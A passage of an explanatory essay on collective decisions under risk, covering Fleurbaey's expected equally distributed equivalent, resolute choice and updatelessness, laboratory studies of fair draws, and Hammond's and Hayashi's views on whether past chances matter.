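Dominance restricts how the group judges prospects, but it doesn't tell us whether to give up ex ante Pareto or the concern for equality. Fleurbaey argues against ex ante Pareto because it defers to people's uninformed preferences. Suppose the group can either give Alice and Bob 2 each or toss a fair coin that gives 4 to one of them and nothing to the other. Each expects 2 either way, so ex ante Pareto requires the group to be indifferent. But if they knew how the coin would land, the winner would prefer the toss and the loser would prefer equal shares. Fleurbaey thinks the group should give these informed preferences precedence, as we normally do.

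Fleurbaey argues that an impartial group doesn't need to know who will get nothing, because it cares only about the pattern of results and already knows that the pattern will be 4 and 0. This is his reply to the objection that the group is as ignorant as Alice and Bob, who also know that one of them will get nothing but not which one. The missing fact matters a great deal to them, but it doesn't matter to the group. Fleurbaey and colleagues put the point in terms of future losers, who are certain to exist but don't yet know that the gamble is against their interests.

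This reasoning doesn't justify overruling people about every risk. If a single coin flip decides whether Alice and Bob both get 4 or both get nothing, the group doesn't know what pattern will result. It has no better information than they do, so it has no reason to reject their judgement.

Even when the pattern is certain, the argument does not by itself justify an egalitarian preference for equal shares. The gamble has a future winner as well as a future loser, and the winner, if informed, would prefer it, so the group has to weigh one against the other. A utilitarian could accept everything Fleurbaey says about information and still be indifferent, because both options have a total of 4. To prefer equal shares, the group also has to give priority to the worse off. The argument answers the objection that the members' unanimous indifference already rules this out.

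### The equally distributed equivalent

Fleurbaey then looks for a rule that satisfies dominance and respects the members' expectations wherever the argument from ignorance doesn't apply. He keeps two limited versions of Pareto. If there is no risk and everyone is better off under one option, the group must prefer it. If two prospects each give everyone the same as everyone else in every state, the group must prefer the one that gives them all a higher expectation.

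These conditions almost determine the rule. For any unequal outcome, there is some level of utility that the group would judge just as good if everyone had it. Economists call this level the equally distributed equivalent. If we replace the outcome in each state of a prospect with its equally distributed equivalent, dominance requires the group to be indifferent to the change. Everyone now faces the same risk, so the second Pareto condition requires the group to go by the expected value. The group therefore ranks prospects by their expected equally distributed equivalent. Fleurbaey derives the maximization of an expected value from dominance and Pareto for equal risks, rather than assuming it.

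In a leading example, the score of a prospect is

Σₛ πₛ × φ⁻¹[(φ(u₁ₛ) + … + φ(uₙₛ)) / n],

where πₛ is the probability of state s, uᵢₛ is what person i gets in that state, φ is an increasing function that flattens, such as the square root, and φ⁻¹ reverses it. With square roots, the group averages the roots of what people get in each state, squares the result, and then averages over the states.

If Alice's utility is 1 and Bob's is 0, the average of their square roots is ½, and squaring that gives an equally distributed equivalent of ¼. The table compares this rule with a simpler one that adds the square roots of final utilities and averages those sums.

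| Option | Each expects | Sum of roots | Expected equally distributed equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss for the one good | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| One coin by which both get 1 or both get 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 each for certain | 0.3 | 1.10 | 0.3 |

Under Fleurbaey's rule, the agent accepts the shared gamble in the second row, as both members want. It refuses the coin toss for the good and gives each member 0.3 instead, although both expect 0.5 from the toss. Under the sum of roots, the agent refuses both gambles. Inequality can't explain its refusal of the shared gamble, because Alice and Bob get the same as each other however the coin lands.

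Fleurbaey also describes rules that respect expectations more often. For example, the group could give a weight of ¾ to whoever is worse off in each state and ¼ to whoever is better off. It would still score the coin toss at 0.25. But if Alice is better off than Bob in every state, her weight is always ¼ and his is always ¾, so the group ranks such prospects by ¼ of her expectation plus ¾ of his. It therefore follows Alice and Bob whenever they agree about such prospects, even if the gap between them is large.

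### Is it paternalist to refuse?

Gustafsson's Case One shows what is wrong with the sum of roots by considering only one person. With the amounts from Case Two, suppose Alice can have either 1 for certain or a fair coin flip that gives her 1.6 or 0.5. Her expectation from the flip is 1.05. But the average root is ½ × (√1.6 + √0.5), or about 0.99, which is less than the root of 1, so the group refuses the flip on her behalf. Nobody else is affected, so if 1.05 correctly measures how good the flip is for her, the refusal looks like plain paternalism.

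The philosopher Toby Ord gives a case in which the same rule chooses an option that is both less equal and worse for everyone in expectation. Alexandrie (2023), in *Must Prioritarians be Antiegalitarian?*, works through it with square roots. In the first option, a fair coin determines whether two people get 4 each or 100 each, so each expects 52. In the second, one person gets 36 and the other gets 49 for certain. The expected sum of the roots is 12 for the first option and 13 for the second, so the group chooses the second. The rule applies the same square root to differences between people and between states, so the priority it gives the worse off also makes it averse to risk.

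Many prioritarians accept that their view sometimes violates ex ante Pareto. Alexandrie lists Wlodek Rabinowicz, Fleurbaey, and Matthew Adler and Nils Holtug among them. He lists Hilary Greaves, Broome and Gustafsson among those who consider such violations a strong argument against prioritarianism. Adler and Holtug reply to Ord that prioritarians attach no intrinsic importance to inequality, so his case shouldn't trouble them more than other violations of Pareto. Alexandrie finds this unconvincing because utilitarians attach no intrinsic importance to distribution either, and that alone doesn't answer the objection that they neglect it.

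Fleurbaey's rule avoids the problem in both cases. With only one person, the square cancels the root, so the rule scores Alice's coin at 1.05 and accepts it. In Ord's case, it scores the shared gamble at 52 and the unequal option at 42.25 (6.5²). Alexandrie points out that the rule ranks riskless outcomes the same way the sum of roots does, so a prioritarian can adopt it and still maximize expected utility.

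The group still refuses the coin toss for the good. It accepts a certain 0.3 for each member when both could expect 0.5 from the toss, and it would accept any certain amount above 0.25. How much it will sacrifice depends on φ. If φ raises utilities to the power 0.9 instead of taking square roots, the group refuses the toss only for a certain amount above about 0.46 each. But any rule of this kind that prefers equality will sometimes turn down a gamble that both members want. The group can at least say that it acts for whoever would lose. Whether that is enough depends on whether someone who knowingly accepts a fair gamble can complain about losing it. If Alice and Bob understand the toss and ask for it, each can reasonably object that the group is protecting them from a risk that was theirs to take.

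### The welfare of people the decision can't affect

A less obvious problem with Fleurbaey's rule is that the welfare of unaffected people can change the group's choice. Suppose Alice can have a utility of 2 for certain or a fair coin flip between 4.2 and 0.2, which gives her an expected utility of 2.2. Bob is dead, and his life had a utility of 2. If the rule uses square roots and includes both people, the certain option scores 2 and the gamble about 1.93, so the group refuses the gamble. If Bob's life had a utility of 0, the scores would be 0.5 and 0.55, and the group would accept it. It is hard to see why the choice for Alice should depend on how good Bob's life was.

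If the group counted only people who are still alive, its evaluation would change when Bob died. While he was alive, it might plan to refuse the gamble on Alice's behalf, but after his death it would accept the gamble, even if everyone had foreseen his death. Fleurbaey calls this dependence on the date a deep failure of rationality. A group that chose the ex post approach in order to keep its plans could then fail to keep them. The group can be consistent over time only if it keeps counting everyone it counted at the start.

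Fleurbaey shows that no adjustment of φ removes the problem. Suppose we require the group to follow the expectations of those who share an equal risk when everyone else has a fixed utility. Now compare three prospects, where ε is a small positive number:

| | Alice, heads | Alice, tails | Bob, heads | Bob, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 + ε | ε | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Third | 3 − ε | 1 − ε | 3 − ε | 1 − ε |

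The group must rank the first option above the second, because only Alice is affected and her expectation is higher. It must rank the second above the third, because Alice and Bob share the same risk and both expect less from the third. So it must rank the first above the third. But on heads, the third gives them almost 3 each, while the first gives them about 4 and 2. On tails, the third gives them almost 1 each, while the first gives them about 0 and 2. If ε is small enough, a group that prefers equality ranks the third above the first in both states, and dominance then requires it to rank the third at least as high overall. The requirements are therefore incompatible with any preference for equality. Fleurbaey proves that they imply a weighted sum of expected utilities, and his premises are much weaker than Harsanyi's.

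This result makes the ex post approach harder to defend. The argument from future losers justifies ignoring members' expectations when the group knows that someone will lose. When Alice gambles alone, the group doesn't know whether anyone will lose, and her choice takes nothing from Bob. But an egalitarian who wants to satisfy dominance must sometimes overrule her.

### Pareto for known risks only

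Mongin and Pivato (2018) emphasize that Harsanyi's theorem doesn't extend well to cases where people form their own probabilities. They propose a compromise for what they call twofold uncertainty, in which some of the uncertainty is objective, like a coin toss, and some is subjective, like the weather next winter. One version applies the Pareto principle only to the objective risks that remain once the subjective facts are fixed. The group must then follow its members when they agree about a gamble on a coin, but need not do so when the gamble is on the weather.

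The group still maximizes expected utility, with a utility function that is a weighted sum of its members' utilities. It can form its own beliefs about the winter, so with equal weights it refuses the bet on the estate. This avoids spurious unanimity when members disagree about facts whose probabilities are subjective, and it still lets people take risks whose odds everyone knows. Pivato and Tchouante's principle for almost-objective uncertainty has a similar effect without assuming that any event has an objective probability.

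But the compromise doesn't help a group that cares about equal results. The group must still choose the option with the wide gap over the one with the narrow gap, because both members expect more from it. Fleurbaey considers this a mistake even though Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, because the group knows that one of them will end up with only 9. The compromise also requires the group to decide which probabilities are objective. That is easy for a coin, but members who disagree about a climate model may also disagree about whether its forecasts count as objective.

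### The same rule for states and for people

*Consistency in collective decision-making under uncertainty* (Gonzalez and Huynh, 2026) examines how the way a group combines people's interests must relate to how each person combines possible states. Its main axiom, aggregation consistency, requires that if the group would choose the same options in every state, it must also choose them before anyone knows the state. For example, if a government would invest in adapting to climate change under both high and low warming, it should also do so while the amount of warming is uncertain.

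This resembles dominance, but Gonzalez and Huynh also require the group to treat its members alike and respect unanimity when it compares their evaluations of the options. Everyone must use the same method to evaluate an uncertain option, and that method must treat the states symmetrically. Suppose the group can either toss a coin for the good or give Alice and Bob 0.3 each. The toss gives Alice 1 and Bob 0 on heads, and the reverse on tails. If the group prefers 0.3 each in one state, it must also prefer it in the other, because the states differ only in who gets the good. Aggregation consistency then requires the group to choose 0.3 each before the toss. But if Alice and Bob judge the toss by its expectation, both value it at 0.5 beforehand, so unanimity requires the group to choose the toss.

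The conflict disappears if Alice and Bob are as averse to risk as the group is to inequality. Suppose each of them evaluates an even chance of 1 or 0 by averaging the square roots and squaring the result. Each then values it at 0.25 and prefers a certain 0.3, so the group can choose equal shares with their approval. Gonzalez and Huynh prove that, under their conditions, the group must maximize exactly the same function of people's utilities that each person uses to combine their own utilities across states.

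Further conditions narrow down that function. Under one set, it transforms each utility, for instance by taking its square root, averages the results, and then reverses the transformation. Under another, it is either the minimum or the maximum. With the minimum, each person judges an option by its worst state and the group judges it by its worst-off member, so the coin toss is worth nothing to anyone.

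Gonzalez and Huynh present their axioms as norms for how people should evaluate uncertain options, and they require everyone to use the same procedure. But real members may differ in how cautious they are, and someone can be willing to gamble with her own prospects while objecting to large inequalities between people. The result also depends on what the numbers measure. If they are utilities constructed from Alice's and Bob's own choices among gambles, both already evaluate prospects by the plain average, so the group must use the plain average across people too, which is Harsanyi's sum with equal weights.

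## Keeping to the plan made earlier

A group that judges only final outcomes has no reason to toss Diamond's coin unless it counts the toss as part of the outcome. Anyone who defends the coin, and the square-root rule for expectations that favours it, must explain why the group shouldn't toss again once the coin has landed. *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2018) retells a story that the economist Mark Machina used in 1989 to explain this. A mother has two children, Abby and Ben, and one treat that she can't divide. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright, so she tosses, and Abby wins. Ben points out that his mother prefers a toss to giving Abby the treat, so by her own preferences she should toss again. She refuses because Ben has already had his chance.

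Ben's argument relies on separability, because it treats the choice after the toss as if it were the whole problem. His mother can refuse another toss because the first one still matters to her after it is over. McClennen calls such an agent resolute. A resolute agent compares whole plans at the start, picks one, and carries it out even where a fresh evaluation would favour something else.

### What a resolute group gains

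McClennen's main argument for resolve is that a resolute agent does better by its own standards. We can check this with the couple who hope to move to California. Before the news about Bob's job, the plan with Atlanta as the fallback scores 0.437, and the plan with Boston as the fallback scores 0.368.

Without resolve, the couple either ends up with Boston as their fallback or pays a broker to keep Atlanta. If they are resolute, they turn down every offer and get the full 0.437 without paying. Their preferences before the news are the same either way, and being resolute satisfies them best.

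*On The Independence Axiom*, a post on LessWrong, uses this kind of reasoning to argue that an agent can violate independence without being open to exploitation. It claims that dynamic consistency alone prevents the losses, so an agent can safely give up separability (which the post calls consequentialism). The post first claimed that foresight also protects an agent, but Thornley replied in the comments that an agent with foresight can still pay for something it could have had for free, as the couple do with the broker. The author accepted the correction, which makes resolve look more attractive compared with foresight.

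Another commenter used the philosopher Derek Parfit's hitchhiker to show what an agent can lose if she foresees her later choices but can't resolve to keep to a plan. A driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and will take her to the city only if he can tell that she will pay him $100 when they arrive. They both know that she won't see any reason to pay once she is safe. A resolute traveller would pay the $100 anyway. A traveller without that resolve who values her life at $1 million would pay $999,999 for a contract that gives her $100.01 when she pays the driver, because the extra cent would be enough to make her pay.

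These comparisons use the standards the agent had at the start. Once the job has fallen through, Boston is better on a fresh evaluation, so the resolute couple does worse by that standard. McClennen's argument therefore works only if the couple still has reason to care about how things looked before the news.

### Still counting California

Garrabrant thinks the couple has a reason to keep to their plan. When they learn that Bob didn't get the job, they still see Atlanta and Boston as parts of the two plans they compared at the start. Bob had an 80% chance of getting what he most wanted, so it is fair for Alice to get her way in the other 20% of cases. They don't want to switch to Boston, so they won't pay to do so.

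He calls this attitude updateless. An updateless agent changes its beliefs when it gets news, but it still cares about the possibilities that the news has ruled out. In a 2022 comment quoted in *On The Independence Axiom*, he said every argument for utility he knew of assumes that agents stop caring about those possibilities.

Garrabrant's view goes further than keeping a promise, because it can also apply to a plan the couple never made. Suppose they never discussed a fallback because Bob already had the offer, and then the money for the job disappeared overnight. Garrabrant says they might ask what they would have planned if they had thought about it, and do that. They would then move to Atlanta.

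This is hard on Bob. He gets 0.2 in Atlanta when he could have had 0.6 in Boston, and his good prospects in California are gone. He didn't favour the Atlanta fallback beforehand. It was a concession to Alice that he could easily make while he had an 80% chance of California. Garrabrant needs to explain why Bob should still make it after losing out on California. "You had a good chance" is a more convincing answer if Bob accepted the plan than if the couple only worked out later what they would have planned.

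### Case Two judged from the start

The case for resolve is stronger when both members gain from it, as they do in Gustafsson's Case Two. There, a group that applies the square-root rule after the toss always gives Alice and Bob 1 each, although both would expect more if the group always took the split of 1.6 and 0.5.

Gustafsson describes a resolute version of the rule that avoids this. The group chooses one point in the decision tree, which he calls the privileged node, and calculates everyone's expectations from there. Later it may choose only options that belong to a feasible plan with the highest score from the privileged node. If that node is the moment before the toss, always taking the split scores highest, at about 2.05, against 2.01 and 2.00 for the other plans. The group therefore takes the split however the coin lands, and each member expects 1.05 instead of 1.

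The result doesn't depend on square roots. Always taking the split beats equal shares because both members expect more. It also beats taking the split only on heads, which would raise Alice's expectation by 0.25 but lower Bob's by 0.30. Under any rule that gives priority to people with poor expectations, Bob's loss outweighs Alice's gain.

Giving up separability is a problem for anyone who thinks that only consequences matter. Suppose two groups can each choose between equal shares and a split that favours Alice. One group tossed a coin to decide who would be favoured, and the other didn't. The same outcomes are available to both, but a resolute rule can prescribe the split for the first group and equal shares for the second. Gustafsson considers this a significant departure from consequentialism.

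### When does the plan begin?

Gustafsson first objects that the choice of privileged node seems arbitrary. We could always have drawn a larger tree that began earlier, and starting our drawing at a particular point doesn't give that point moral significance.

In the couple's case, suppose Bob does badly in his interview for the job, which reduces his chance of getting it from 80% to 5%. Atlanta is the better fallback when judged from before the interview. Boston is better when judged from afterwards, because it scores 0.4 × 0.62, or 0.248, while Atlanta scores 0.97 × 0.24, or about 0.233. When Bob doesn't get the job, the couple has the same options and preferences either way, but where they spend the rest of their lives depends on whether they judge the fallbacks from before or after the interview.

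The starting point would be less arbitrary if each agent used the first choice it ever faced. Gustafsson replies with the version of Case Two in which Alice decides if the coin lands heads and Bob decides if it lands tails, and supposes that neither has faced a choice before. Alice's starting point then comes after the coin has landed heads, so she chooses equal shares. Bob does the same if it lands tails, so the original problem recurs.

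The beginning of time could serve as everyone's shared starting point, but from that point, some people who exist now might never have been born. To calculate Bob's expected well-being at the beginning of time, we need to know how well off he would be in the histories where he never lives, and Gustafsson doubts that a person who never lives has any level of well-being.

Setting that level at zero makes the calculation possible but gives strange results. Suppose Alice was certain to be born, Bob had a one-in-four chance, and each has a life worth 1. Alice's initial expectation is 1 and Bob's is 0.25. When the group later decides between them, the square-root rule gives a small benefit to Bob about twice the weight of the same benefit to Alice. Their lives are equally good, so he gets this priority only because he was unlikely to be born.

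A better starting point than any of these is the moment when the group's members founded it or agreed on a plan. All of them existed then and had definite expectations. Everyone who later acts for the group can calculate from that same point, so if Alice and Bob agreed before the toss, each of them takes the split when their turn comes. The date still affects the result, since a couple who first make plans after the interview will choose Boston. But the date isn't arbitrary in the way the first point in a drawing is, because the members took on obligations to each other then.

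Keeping to an earlier plan works less well across groups and over long periods. If one committee decides when the coin lands heads and another when it lands tails, and they have no common agreement, their members can again expect to lose. New members also cause problems. Suppose Carol joins after the toss. She never had the chances that the plan gave the others, so she can reasonably ask the group to calculate her expectations from the day she joined. But if the group resets everyone's starting point whenever someone joins, a member who has lost a draw can reopen it by recruiting someone new.

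### Favouring the better-off on purpose

Gustafsson's other main objection is that the resolute rule loses the priority for the worse off that made prioritarianism attractive. If the coin lands heads, the group takes 0.5 from Bob so that Alice can have 0.6 more. A resolute group would still do this if Alice gained only 0.51, because a split of 1.51 and 0.5 gives each member an expected 1.005 before the toss.

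After the toss, nothing is uncertain, and the group knowingly favours the person who is better off. The group could say that it gives priority according to people's expectations at the start. Gustafsson replies that it would be strange to give those expectations any weight once the group knows how the coin landed.

Gustafsson still thinks that these expectations matter before the toss, and a defender of resolve can use this as a premise. If they do matter, the group has a reason before the toss to want to be the kind of group that will take the split. But it has no choice to make then, so it can satisfy this reason only by what it does later. Gustafsson can agree and still reject the resolute rule, because he thinks that prioritarians face a problem either way.

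The seriousness of the objection depends on why the group cared about expectations. A group that cared about them because it wanted to help those whose lives go worst will find the objection hard to answer. But a group that agrees with Diamond that people have a claim to a fair chance can reply that Alice and Bob had equal chances of the larger share, and that it is now honouring the result.

The objection affects Garrabrant's couple, whose move to Atlanta leaves Bob with 0.2, although each of them would have at least 0.4 in Boston. It doesn't affect Machina's mother, because neither child is worse off than the other before she hands over the treat.

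### Can a group want one thing and do another?

*Money-Pump Arguments* raises a more general problem for resolve. An agent's preferences should take account of everything it cares about, so if the couple prefers Boston when the job falls through, moving to Atlanta is irrational. If making the plan caused them to prefer Atlanta instead, they avoid the pump only by giving up the preferences it was supposed to discredit. Changing their preferences may also be so burdensome that they won't do it, which leaves them exploitable again.

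The couple could instead say that they value sticking to the plan. Gustafsson objects that their reasons for making it no longer apply, and that having made it isn't itself a reason to carry it out. If they keep to it because they could have avoided a loss earlier, they are letting a sunk cost influence them.

Thornley raised the first part of this objection in response to *On The Independence Axiom*, and its author replied that an agent can have a single, lasting preference about the whole course of events. Such an agent never prefers to deviate from its plan, so it neither acts against its preferences nor changes them. There seems to be a conflict only if we assume that the agent's real preferences are just about what can still happen.

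The post's main example was an investor who maximizes the long-run growth rate of wealth. One commenter objected that agents who satisfy independence also stick to their plans. To support the argument, the example would have to show the investor keeping to a plan that a fresh evaluation would reject. Another commenter argued that the investor behaves like someone who maximizes the expected logarithm of final wealth, which satisfies independence. The author replied that the two choose differently when gains add up instead of compounding.

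Garrabrant's couple is a clearer example, since they would choose Boston if they evaluated their options afresh, but they still go to Atlanta. They can also say that they have preferred the same overall plan throughout. But then they still care about a life in California that they can no longer have. In a single person, this would be hard to tell from refusing to accept bad luck. A couple may have a better reason, because each can owe something to the other.

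### What an agreement can add

Gustafsson's claim that a past decision isn't itself a reason is plausible for private resolutions, because someone who has resolved to run every morning can release herself whenever she likes. But if Bob accepted a plan in return for Alice's acceptance, he can't release himself from it.

In Case Two, if the coin lands heads, Alice can remind Bob that she would have had to accept 0.5 on tails so that he could have 1.6. He was happy with those terms when he might have won. If he now insists on equal shares, he is trying to keep the benefit of the agreement on tails without accepting the smaller share on heads. Alice's complaint is about what he owes her now, so it doesn't depend on sunk costs. She is also unlikely to agree to cancel the agreement, because she would lose 0.6 by going back to equal shares.

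Alice has a similar argument for Atlanta, although Bob always preferred Boston as the fallback. Before California came up, the couple would have moved to Boston, which is worth 0.4 to her and 0.6 to him. The plan with Atlanta as the fallback raised her expected utility to 0.52 and his to 0.84. With Boston as the fallback, his would have been 0.92 and hers still only 0.4. If she agreed to follow him to California in exchange for Atlanta as the fallback, she was asking for the only share of the gain she would get.

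An agreement like this answers much of the objection that resolve is irrational, but a planner who acts for future generations has no agreement with them. In the version where the money disappears overnight, Bob never agreed to Atlanta, and Alice can say only that he should have. The reply also may not defend violations of independence. If we count a broken agreement as part of the outcome, much as Broome does with losing a fair toss, the couple's choices may fit expected utility after all. *On The Independence Axiom* objects that if we can always redescribe outcomes like this, no behaviour would count as violating independence. That is a fair point about the axiom, but the agreement still matters just as much to Alice.

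### The loser's reason to ask again

In one respect, groups find it harder than individuals to be resolute. A person who breaks a diet both enjoys the food and suffers the consequences. When a group draws lots, however, another draw would benefit the loser and worsen the winner's chances, and the loser can appeal to the group's preference for fair chances, as Ben did. The loser has reason to ask for another draw as long as the group can change the result. If the members who made the plan leave, their successors may also feel less bound by it.

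On the other hand, a draw, unlike a diet, produces a winner who has every reason to defend the result. Trautmann and Wakker (2010), in *Process Fairness and Dynamic Consistency*, add that organizations can help people accept a draw. For example, when a team has one attractive task that it can't divide, its manager can encourage members to judge the procedure instead of the result, or use contracts to keep them in the team through rounds they lose, as long as they can expect to gain over time.

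Trautmann and Wakker also thought that resolve can work without such devices, because the risks people took earlier remain relevant afterwards. They describe a game in which a random draw offers one player either a whole pie or nothing, and the rest goes to a passive second player. If the first player rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A player offered nothing might reject it out of resentment, but one who cares about fair procedures accepts it because they had an equal chance of being offered the whole pie. However, Trautmann and Wakker thought it most likely that people would judge the chances before a draw and the result afterwards. They knew of no study that had directly tested this.

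### Do people keep to fair draws?

Trautmann and van de Kuilen later ran such a test with 202 people in a laboratory. In each pair, a random draw decided which player would get €9 and which would get €1 if both accepted. If either refused, they got €2 each. Each player could expect €5 if both always accepted, so insisting on equality was worse for everyone in expectation, as it is in Case Two.

Among players who decided before the draw, 42% were willing to accept €1 if they lost, compared with 27% of those who decided after losing. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.078). The experimenters then let the first group reconsider after the draw. Among those who had agreed to accept €1 and then lost, 56% withdrew their agreement when the odds were known, and 42% when they were unknown. Each of these two percentages is based on only about ten people, but they suggest that people who agree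 in advance to accept the result often change their minds after losing.

These players had money at stake, and they might also have doubted that their partners would accept a loss. Andreoni and colleagues avoided both problems by asking people to decide for others. In their experiments, 702 participants divided lottery tickets between two poor families in Kenya. One of twenty tickets would win $10 for the family that held it. A computer had already assigned ten, for example eight to family A and two to family B, and the participant assigned the other ten.

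Most participants used their tickets to even out the overall chances, which in this example meant giving two to A and eight to B. Some then learned that the winning ticket was among the ten they had assigned, and were unexpectedly allowed to reassign them. In the main treatments, participants evened out the overall chances and then switched to five tickets each in 44.3% of cases. They evened out the chances and kept that allocation in only 17.2%.

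Switching can undo the equal chances that the first allocation created. Suppose the computer gives all ten of its tickets to A, and the participant gives all of hers to B. Each family then has a 50% chance. But if she plans to divide her tickets equally whenever one of them is the winner, A's overall chance is ½ + ½ × ½ = 75%. Experience with both kinds of decision didn't make participants less likely to switch.

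Andreoni and colleagues also let 72 participants rule out later changes. Those who had never revised an earlier allocation did so more than 65% of the time, while those who had always switched from equal overall chances to equal division did so only 17% of the time and asked to keep the option of changing more than half the time. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people saw their switching as a weakness. When participants had to give instructions in advance, many asked for an equal overall chance at first and an equal division later if one of their own tickets was the winner.

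Many of these people were therefore carrying out a plan, but not the kind that McClennen recommends. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that they want each action to be fair when they take it, whatever this does to the overall chances. The families took no part in the decision, so there was no agreement to honour and no winner to object. A group whose members have agreed to a draw might behave differently. But if it follows the same principle as these participants, it will choose equal shares after the toss in Case Two, as it planned to. Alice and Bob will then still expect 1 each, when they could have expected 1.05.

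## Counting past chances in the evaluation

Machina's mother gives Abby the treat even though a fresh evaluation would favour another toss. A resolute agent accepts this mismatch between what it judges best now and what it does. A group could avoid the mismatch if its present judgement took account of the chances people have already had. It can either describe outcomes in more detail, so that losing a fair draw is a different outcome from being passed over, or leave the outcomes as they are and let past chances change each member's weight.

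### Losing a fair draw as a different outcome

Broome's reply to Diamond takes the first route. Suppose losing a fair draw is worth 0.2 to the loser and being passed over is worth 0. Then the coin toss totals 1.2, and giving the good to Alice outright totals 1. If the coin lands heads and Alice gets the good, the total is still 1.2, because Bob lost fairly. A second toss would also total 1.2 at best, so the committee has no reason to hold one and will refuse if it costs anything. If the committee ignored the result and gave the good to Bob, Alice would have won and been passed over, and the total would be 1. The committee therefore prefers the coin and stands by the result, while adding up utilities and averaging over chances as Harsanyi recommended.

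In Mongin's interview, Hammond says that the equity he would include in each person's consequences could cover opportunities as well as results, and that Broome and Machina have discussed much the same idea. But Machina's own defence of the mother lets her preferences depend on the chance that Ben has already had, instead of redescribing the outcomes. Machina therefore rejects what Hammond calls consequentialism. Hammond compares fairness with rights, which he thinks should matter only as far as they benefit the people who have them.

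On that view, the 0.2 has to be a benefit to Bob. Perhaps he would resent being passed over but can accept losing a draw. If he doesn't care how he lost, it is hard to see how he benefits, although Diamond would still want the committee to toss the coin. Hammond can answer that welfare, in his sense, is an ethical measure and need not match Bob's feelings. But then the 0.2 reflects the committee's opinion that it treated Bob fairly, and asking Bob won't reveal whether the number is right. Fleurbaey and colleagues count the fairness of the lottery separately from a person's utility, which already includes any anxiety caused by the risk.

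### When one branch depends on another

In the example, the committee keeps to the coin's result because the good is worth the same to both people. Suppose instead that it is worth 1.1 to Alice and 1 to Bob, and let v be the value of losing a fair draw. If the committee follows the coin, the average total is 1.05 + v. Giving Alice the good without a toss totals 1.1, so the committee prefers the toss whenever v is above 0.05. But if the coin lands tails, giving Bob the good totals 1 + v and giving it to Alice totals 1.1, so the committee keeps to the result only if v is above 0.1. With v = 0.07, the committee prefers the toss beforehand, at 1.12 against 1.1, but if the coin lands tails, it breaks its plan and gives the good to Alice.

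An agent that maximizes expected utility over fixed outcomes can't do this, because Bob's outcome on heads depends on what the committee would have done on tails. If Alice would have got the good either way, Bob never had a fair chance at it. Breaking the plan on tails therefore makes the outcome on heads worse too, but once the coin has landed tails, the committee no longer counts that loss.

One repair is to count the broken plan as a harm to Bob. If winning a draw and then being refused the good is worth −0.05 to him, giving the good to Alice on tails totals 1.05, less than the 1.07 from keeping the plan. This fits Hammond's suggestion that consequences should include whether an agent honours an earlier resolution, if that is ethically relevant. But the repair works only if the harm is large enough, which nothing guarantees.

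Garrabrant's couple shows how detailed the descriptions of outcomes may have to be. With an 80% chance of California, they plan on Atlanta as their fallback, but with a 5% chance they plan on Boston. To describe them as maximizing expected utility, we have to record how likely Bob was to get the job as well as the fact that he missed out on it, so that Atlanta after an 80% chance is a different outcome from Atlanta after a 5% chance. Fleurbaey and colleagues allow for this by evaluating each person's final situation using everything that person could have received and how likely each possibility was.

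### What redescription does to Hammond's argument

When outcomes are described in this much detail, almost any behaviour can count as maximizing expected utility. If a committee keeps tossing coins, we can say it prefers the loser to lose after twenty tosses instead of nineteen. If the couple pays a penny to switch from Atlanta to Boston, we can say they preferred reaching Boston after a change of mind to going there directly.

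Hammond grants that this is a tautology. Sen claims that even when consequences are defined very broadly, judging an act by its consequences can still differ from judging it partly by duties. Hammond replies that we can always remove the difference by counting more things as consequences. He would rather people argue about which consequences are ethically relevant.

Whether a fair chance is relevant is a sensible question to argue about, but it is the one Diamond raised. If it is relevant, he was right about the coin, and axioms about decision trees can't show otherwise. To keep redescription from justifying every choice, the committee needs an independent reason for each distinction it draws. Bob has a complaint if the committee passed him over but not if he lost fairly, which is a reason to distinguish those two outcomes, but there is no comparable reason to care whether he lost after nineteen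 tosses or twenty.

Redescription also causes a problem for Hammond's proof, which applies to every logically possible tree and lets any consequence appear at the end of any branch. Some trees must therefore lead with certainty to "Alice gets the good and Bob loses after a fair draw", even though they contain no draw. We can make sense of this by supposing the draw took place before the tree begins.

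The mixtures in the independence axiom are harder to make sense of. In one, a fair coin decides between "Alice gets the good and Bob never had a chance" and "Bob gets the good and Alice never had a chance". If the coin decides, both had a chance, so the descriptions of the outcomes are false. We could suppose instead that a corrupt official has already chosen the recipient and the committee doesn't know whom. The even odds then describe only the committee's ignorance. But someone who thinks that ignorance is enough for a fair chance could say that every outright gift also involves a fair chance, as Harsanyi did when he appealed to the great lottery of life.

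Hammond holds that a complete ethical theory should handle even hypothetical problems. But a tree whose outcomes contradict its branches doesn't describe a problem that anyone could face. If we leave such trees out, the committee that values a fair loss at 0.2 can still maximize expected utility, but Hammond's proof no longer shows that it must. So his theorem counts against Diamond's preference only if the descriptions of outcomes leave out past chances.

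### The ant and the grasshopper

Hayashi (2011), in *Consistent updating of social welfare functions*, changes how the group evaluates outcomes and leaves the outcomes themselves unchanged. He argues that a group should reject the view that the past matters only for the information it gives, even if an individual may accept it. He calls this view forward-lookingness, and Hammond and Machina call it consequentialism.

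His main example is Aesop's fable. Ant and Grasshopper each have 2 units of food in summer and can store it. Ant eats 1 unit and saves the other, while Grasshopper eats both. In winter only Ant's unit is left. In an ancient version of the story, Ant keeps it. In Disney's version, the ants take Grasshopper in and feed him.

If a planner divides the last unit equally, Ant gets 1 in summer and ½ in winter, and Grasshopper gets 2 and ½. A dynamically consistent planner would have had to approve that distribution in the summer, when it looked plainly unfair. If the planner lets Ant keep the unit, it has to explain why without mentioning the summer. Two possible explanations both refer to the summer. The first is that Ant cares more about eating in winter, which Hayashi points out only means that Ant was willing to give up more summer food for it. The second is that equal division would leave Ant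 with less overall, which counts what each ate in the summer.

The past can matter to a group even when it matters to none of its members, because the group compares them with each other. In Hayashi's model, each member adds up utility over time, discounting later periods. What Ant ate last summer adds the same amount to Ant's total whatever happens in winter, so it can't change which winter outcome Ant prefers. But a group that cares about equality compares Ant's total with Grasshopper's, and that comparison depends partly on what each ate last summer.

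Hayashi doesn't think a group should carry out an old plan just because it once approved it. That would make the group a "slave" of the past that does no thinking of its own in the present. He compares the group to a court, which has to trace what happened and what might have happened to work out the right compensation, but must still reach its own judgement.

### Which welfare functions survive

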